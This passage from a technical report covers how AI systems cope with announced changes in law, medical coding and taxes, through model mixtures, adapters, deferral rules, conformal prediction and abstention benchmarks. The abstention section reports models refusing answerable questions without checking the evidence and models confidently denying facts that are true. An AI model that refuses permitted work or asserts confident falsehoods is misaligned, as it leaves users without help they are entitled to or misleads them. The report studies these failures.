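If old cases need the old rule for years, a developer can keep weights for both periods. *TiMoE*, by Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), is a system of six small language models, each trained on two years of web text between 2013 and 2024. Given the date of a question, the software excludes every model whose training period is later. It then combines the others' probabilities for the next word:

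P(next word) = w₁P₁(next word) + w₂P₂(next word) + …,

where the weights w add up to 1. In the better versions, a router, a small network that reads the text, sets these weights.

Excluding later models produced up to 15% fewer answers that were right only for a later year, but older models can still outweigh the newest one. Suppose a rule changed in 2023, and only the newest of the six models has learned the new version. If that model gives the new answer a probability of 90%, the other five give it 0%, and all six have equal weight, the combined probability is 15%. Splitting the training text among models also lowered average accuracy on eight ordinary tests, to 49.6% for the best version, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text.

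*LexTempus* uses adapters instead of whole models. Santosh and Vuong kept GPT-2 frozen and trained one adapter on the incoming court judgments. When the model's errors in predicting the text rose sharply, the software froze that adapter and started another. To answer a question, a router measures the distance d between the question's embedding and the closest group of texts each adapter was trained on. It then averages the adapters' weights, with each adapter counting in proportion to 1/d.

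This router doesn't use the date, so it has the same weakness as similarity search on amended statutes. Two questions about a tenant's emailed objection, one from December 2024 and one from February 2025, would get almost the same mixture of adapters. The reported gains are in predicting text. On human rights judgments, *LexTempus* reached a perplexity of 2.46, compared with 3.22 for ordinary fine-tuning (lower is better). Choosing adapters by similarity contributed little, since weighting them equally gave 2.50.

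In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) trained a single classifier on one period after another, without a router. The tasks were to label British and European legislation by topic and to identify the human rights at issue in court cases. When the researchers tested each model on the next period, training in date order beat training on shuffled data on two of six tasks and did worse on the other four, apparently because the classifier relied too much on recent data. Methods that limit forgetting, including LoRA, recovered most of these losses and often improved on the shuffled version. The researchers tested only on later documents because they saw little practical need for good performance on past data, but courts that still apply replaced statutes do have that need.

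Prior and colleagues object that *ChronosLex* and *LexTempus* adapt only after new law appears in their training data. A developer could avoid this delay by training a new adapter on the published act and on synthetic documents about it. Software would then use the old adapter for events before the effective date and the new one for later events. The same mechanism would handle questions asked before the effective date, questions asked after it, and old cases. Removing the new adapter would reverse the update. Like date-filtered retrieval, this approach would still need the correct date of the facts and exceptions for transitional rules.

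### When only the coding changes

Sometimes translating a model's inputs is enough to prepare it for a change. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A risk model trained on the old codes would not recognise the new ones. If it treated a missing code as the absence of a diagnosis, a patient with diabetes would appear not to have the disease after the switch.

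When medical records switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, developers can keep using a model trained on the old codes, without retraining it, by mapping the new codes back to the old ones. For example, ICD-9 had one code for carpal tunnel syndrome, 354.0, whereas ICD-10 has separate codes for the right and left arm. Software can convert all of them to 354.0 without losing any information the old model used. Converting old records to the new codes is harder, because 354.0 doesn't show which arm was affected. A developer who wants a model to use that detail has to wait for new records.

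Mapping also fails where a definition changed. ICD-9 counted a heart attack as acute for up to eight weeks, but ICD-10 does so for only four. A patient in the sixth week would fit the old acute code but not the new one, so the software needs the date of the heart attack as well as the code. Units can also change when a hospital switches to a new record system. If the old system stored blood glucose as 126 milligrams per decilitre and the new one stores the same result as 7.0 millimoles per litre, a model without a conversion would process 7.0 as a dangerously low value.

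Before the switch, the hospital can measure how much accuracy the model will lose and how much of it mapping the codes will recover. Staff code a sample of records under both systems, and analysts run the model on the old codes, the raw new codes and the mapped new codes. They measure the loss by comparing accuracy on the old and raw new codes, and the recovery by comparing accuracy on the raw and mapped new codes. As with law, the version that applies depends on when the events happened. American claims for treatment before October 2015 kept the old codes even if the hospital sent them later, and for hospital stays the discharge date determined which codes applied.

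### A dated switchover

With the effective date known, an operator can prepare the update in stages:

1. Write test cases from the announcement before training anything. For section 574b, these would include emailed objections on 31 December 2024 and 1 January 2025, complete disputes in which the form of the objection matters, and questions about unrelated rules.
2. Run the old and updated systems side by side on real questions, but show users only the old system's answers. The two should disagree only about events on or after the effective date. Any other disagreement may be a side effect.
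3. Check the official gazette again shortly before the switch, in case the legislature has moved the date.
4. Put the updated system into use on the effective date, while the old rule continues to govern earlier events.
5. Record errors separately for events before and after that date, because a single average can hide new errors in old cases.
6. Keep the old weights, and decide in advance who may restore them and at what error rate.

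The test needs many unrelated questions. If an update changes none of 300 previously correct answers, the true rate of damage is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would leave all 300 unchanged only about 5% of the time. At the roughly 10% rate that Öncel and colleagues found on older true-or-false questions, about 30 of the 300 answers would change, but a ten-question test would still show no changes about a third of the time.

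Regulators have adopted parts of this approach. In the United States, a maker of an AI-based medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A scheduled change of diagnosis codes seems well suited to such a plan, because the maker can state the mapping and the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance.

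Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. A provider can't specify a law that nobody has proposed yet, but it could describe a general procedure for updating thresholds or codes. Whether that is specific enough would depend on the case.

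American bank regulators recommended a form of parallel run in their 2011 guidance on model risk. A bank that adjusts a model should compare the forecasts of the original and adjusted versions with actual outcomes, and reconsider the adjustment if the new version does no better. For an announced change, this comparison is informative only after the change takes effect. Until then, outcomes still follow the old conditions, so a version correctly prepared for the new ones may look worse. During that period, the bank has to judge the new version by test cases written from the announcement.

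## When the system should hold back or hand over

Looking up the rule, forecasting the effect and updating the model can all fail or come too late, so a system also needs a way to decide when not to answer. Deferral, which passes the decision to a person or another system, prevents some errors, but it takes somebody's time and makes the user wait.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule for this decision in 1970. A system should answer only if

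(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of deferral,

where p is the probability that its answer is right. If an error costs 10 and deferral costs 1, p has to be above 90%. The system doesn't need to know p exactly. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on.

Suppose a model answers tenancy questions correctly 95% of the time under the old law and 20% of the time where the new law applies. If q is the chance that the change affects a given question, then

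p = 0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q = 0.95 − 0.75q.

This falls below 90% once q exceeds 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. The limit is low because the penalty for an error is high and the model had a margin of only five percentage points. If the penalty were 3 instead of 10, the system could keep answering until q reached about 38%.

For a single question, q combines the chance that the answer depends on the amended section, the chance that the facts fall after the effective date and, for a bill, the chance that it passes. Sorting questions by q is worth the effort. If the amendment affects 5% of tenancy questions, the average loss per question is 0.875 if the system answers all of them and 1 if it defers all of them. If it could recognise the affected 5% and defer only those, the average loss would fall to 0.525.

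### Why the model's confidence doesn't reveal the change

A model's own confidence can't replace q. Suppose the model has learned from old cases that 95% of its answers about emailed objections are right. An email from February 2025 looks just like one from February 2024, so the model's confidence stays at 95%. Under Chow's rule, the system then answers, with an expected loss of 8 instead of 1.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that his rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs an extreme case in which the rule, using probabilities from the training data, accepts every input that the best possible rule would reject. That proof concerns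 categories missing from the training data, but an amended law can have the same effect.

Confidence estimates fitted to one set of questions can fail on another, even when no facts have changed. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked small open models whether their own answers were correct, used questions with known answers to turn the replies into probabilities, and withheld answers that fell below a threshold. With a 50% threshold and probabilities fitted to the test questions themselves, this method clearly beat a simple instruction to answer or abstain. With a 75% threshold and probabilities fitted to a different set of trivia questions, it did worse than the instruction.

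Some methods look for unfamiliar inputs instead. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes Rejectron, an algorithm that compares new inputs with the training data and abstains on those outside a trusted region. It needs a sample of new inputs, which doesn't exist before the effective date. Even after that date, tenants' emails look much as they did before, so the comparison detects little difference.

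The trigger therefore has to come from the announcement. An operator can keep a register of announced changes that lists each change's effective date, its current stage and the provisions or products it affects. Software checks every question against the register, and a match raises q regardless of the model's confidence. Leaving this check to the model would be risky, because models often overlooked the transitional rules in the Chinese case files.

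### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral, but the person who takes over can also be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) therefore proposes "learning to defer", in which a model learns from examples when a particular decision-maker is likely to do better. In the paper's example, a model detects skin cancer but often misses a type without pigment. It should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor misses even more of them, the model should decide. The paper proves that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

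In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that when all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Their method learns this rule from past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer, and it assumes that all cases come from one unchanging distribution.

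After an announced change, a learned rule for handing questions to human reviewers can hand over too few or too many. Suppose the model used to get 95% of questions about emailed objections right and reviewers 90%, so the rule learned to leave these questions to the model. After a new act changes the law on emailed objections, the model gets 20% right, while reviewers who have read the act still get 90%, but the rule continues to leave the questions to the model. If an act instead replaces a complicated exception that only reviewers understood with a simple threshold, the rule will keep sending reviewers questions that software could now answer.

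Training the model and the handover rule together can add to the problem. In Mozannar and Sontag's approach, the model can concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong and neglect the rest. This makes the pair more accurate in stable conditions, but the model may be unable to take over when a reform makes the expert unreliable.

Before the effective date, an operator can give the model and several reviewers the same test cases, written from the announcement. For questions that match the register, the operator can then use the measured accuracies instead of the learned rule. Even twenty cases would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 20%.

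### Prediction intervals

A forecaster can hold back by giving a wider range. Conformal prediction is a popular way to use any model's past errors to set a range that is guaranteed to contain the outcome at least a chosen percentage of the time. With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, the range extends from the forecast by the 90th smallest error in each direction. The guarantee requires past and future data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so the outcome falls within the range at least 90% of the time.

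An announced change breaks the assumption that new cases will resemble past ones. For example, if the 90th smallest past error is 4, the range extends 4 on either side of the forecast. If a tax then cuts average sales from 100 to 80, a model unaware of the tax still gives a range of 96 to 104, which almost always misses actual sales.

Weighted versions of conformal prediction count some past errors more than others. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) cites a method by Tibshirani and colleagues, which assumes that only the inputs change, not their relation to outcomes. It weights each past error by how common its inputs will be divided by how common they were. Nobody knows this ratio in advance, and for a 50-cent tax that has never been in force before, calculating it would mean dividing by zero. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022)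 uses weighted errors to lose less coverage when data drifts, for example by giving recent errors more weight. But on the day before a tax starts, even the most recent errors come from the period without it.

Adaptive versions widen the range after misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate a that the method aims for after every outcome:

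next a = current a + γ × (target − miss),

where a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers a by 4.5 points. If every outcome now misses by more than any of the stored past errors, a falls from 10% to 5.5%, then to 1%, then below zero, where the range becomes infinite. A monthly forecast would miss three times and then give a range that contains every possible value. The method guarantees the right share of hits over long periods, whatever the data does, but not in the months just after a reform. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) confirms that it can be slow to adapt to abrupt changes and offers a version with better local control, but that too has to see outcomes first.

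A forecaster could instead apply conformal prediction to whole reforms. Given nine comparable tax changes, the largest error in forecasting their effects gives a range that covers the tenth change's effect with 90% probability. A 95% range requires nineteen changes. Both figures assume that the new reform is exchangeable with the old ones. That is doubtful for sugar taxes in different countries, but people can at least debate the comparison before the tax starts.

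### How often language models abstain

Language models can abstain in words, but they do so unevenly, as their refusal rates in the German study showed.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention, for reasons such as missing details, false premises or outdated knowledge. Model size made almost no difference, and training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern with unsolvable problems. On questions whose answers had changed between October and December 2024, after the models' cutoffs, more accurate models tended to abstain less. That is a harsh test, because a model without access to recent news can't tell which facts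 have changed. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and o1, are also old.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a system with outdated documents. It tested 27 models on 300 questions about things added to the video game Minecraft after the document collection ended in March 2025, and on 700 questions that the collection could answer. The table gives average percentages.

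| Documents | Admitted not knowing the new facts | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 24.3 |
| One search | 56.4 | 68.5 |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4 | 69.3 |

Further searching barely improved accuracy and made models less likely to abstain. In one case, a model abstained after the first search but later found a passage about a similar creature and answered from that. Other models answered that the new item did not exist. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item and that it would therefore give 0 points, when the answer is 4. A model could deny the existence of a new tax in the same way. Thakur and colleagues did not tell the models that the game might contain newer items, or test whether doing so would help. An operator with a register could easily add such a warning.

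Several recent models abstain too much. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about satellite images. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of 36 attempts at questions with insufficient evidence. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 39% of attempts at answerable recognition questions, usually without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 4% of attempts at those questions.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. With the right answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. Some abstentions in the first version were reasonable, since a model may not know the answer even when it is listed. But because the rate rose so little, an abstention is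 weak evidence that no valid answer was available.

Stating in the prompt how much a wrong answer matters doesn't reliably help either. Moon told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being right exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. In an earlier test that Moon describes, four leading models did abstain more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% they would have scored better by never answering. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model with the reward for abstaining stated in each prompt. When Moon tried something similar, the model did not respond consistently to thresholds it hadn't been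 trained on. For now, the surrounding software should apply the threshold.

Training can make a model abstain more, but the model usually gives fewer useful answers as a result. Thakur and colleagues found that one model trained to abstain did so in 89% of unanswerable cases, up from 36% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models on questions about particular periods, such as who was married to whom in a given year. Supervised training made the models overconfident. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded a correct "No Answer", recognised unanswerable questions better but also risked overconfidence.

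### Responses short of refusal

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports training a family of open models to reply "I don't know" to questions about policies or regulatory records without a clear date or version. That is better than a stale answer, but if only the date is missing, the system can give the answers for before and after the effective date. For example, it can say that objections made from 1 January 2025 can be emailed, while earlier ones need a signed letter. This adds one sentence and needs no reviewer, but the system must know both rules.

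Some models already give both the old and new answers unprompted. When asked about old Vietnamese addresses, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then mentioned the change in 70% of cases. Phan and Nguyen warn that this is safer than a plain outdated answer only if the software that reads the reply doesn't take the first name it finds. A system that passes its output to other software should return the answer for each period in a separate field.

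Hints about a change can also cause errors in answers about things that stayed the same. When Phan and Nguyen put a post-reform date in the question, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed some wards from unchanged provinces in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. An operator should therefore add such hints only to questions that match the register.

Sometimes one course of action works under both the old rule and the new one. A signed letter satisfies both versions of section 574b, so a system that can't establish which one applies can recommend the letter.

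When the size of an effect is uncertain, a wider range shows the uncertainty better than a single number, but it can be too wide to act on. If a tax will probably cut sales from 100 by 10 to 30, and sales normally vary by 4 either way, a range of 66 to 94 is more useful than one widened equally in both directions.

A dated warning needs the least information. It gives the date of the answer, the coming change and the stage that change has reached. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses a helpful rule for the wording, which is that a model may call a future event planned or expected but may not state that it has happened. A general notice that information may be out of date is much less useful, because readers can't tell from it which answers the change affects. Even a specific warning leaves the checking to the user, so it suits a lawyer better than a tenant with a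 deadline tomorrow.

A system that takes actions needs limits on the irreversible ones. Near an effective date, it could draft a notice of termination but wait for approval before sending it, or order part of the stock and leave the rest until parliament has voted. The software should enforce these limits. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models received 6,069 robot instructions with problems such as a missing object, and abstained in only 9% to 39% of cases. Within the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort reduced abstention. These tests did not involve announced changes, but the results give little reason to expect a model to stop by itself.

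### The costs of handing over

Deferral helps only if the person who takes over knows about the change. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can include a fixed penalty for consulting an expert, in addition to the penalty for the expert's errors. In the tenancy example, let the fixed penalty be 1 and suppose that reviewers, like the model, are right 95% of the time under the old law. The table shows how likely the change must be to affect a question before deferring has a lower expected penalty than letting the model answer.

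| Reviewers' accuracy under the new law | Defer if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | Never |

The earlier limit of 6.7% assumed that the cost of 1 also covered reviewers' mistakes. In the last row, reviewers are no better informed than the model, so deferral only adds delay. This can happen in practice. Some published answers to legal questions in Vietnam cited provisions that were not yet in force, and sales planners often adjusted forecasts in the wrong direction. Perhaps nobody knows what effect a country's first sugar tax will have. The system should at least pass on the announcement, its effective date and the neutral forecast with the question, so that the reviewer doesn't start from the same outdated knowledge as the model.

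Announced changes also produce many deferrals at once. Suppose a tenants' association can review 50 questions a day and a new law raises the number of deferred questions to 150 a day. After ten working days, 1,000 questions are waiting, which is twenty days' work. Deferral then does more harm, because tenants may miss deadlines. If the penalty for deferring rises from 1 to 4, the accuracy that Chow's rule requires falls from 90% to 60%, and the system should keep answering until q reaches 47%. Preventing the queue would be better than accepting the many more wrong answers this would allow.

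An announcement makes this easier, because the operator knows roughly when the questions will come and most of them will raise the same issue. In December, a reviewer can check one answer about emailed objections, and from January the system can give it to every tenant whose question matches. Reviewers then only need to see cases the prepared answer doesn't fit, such as an objection that a tenant emailed on 31 December and the landlord read the next day.
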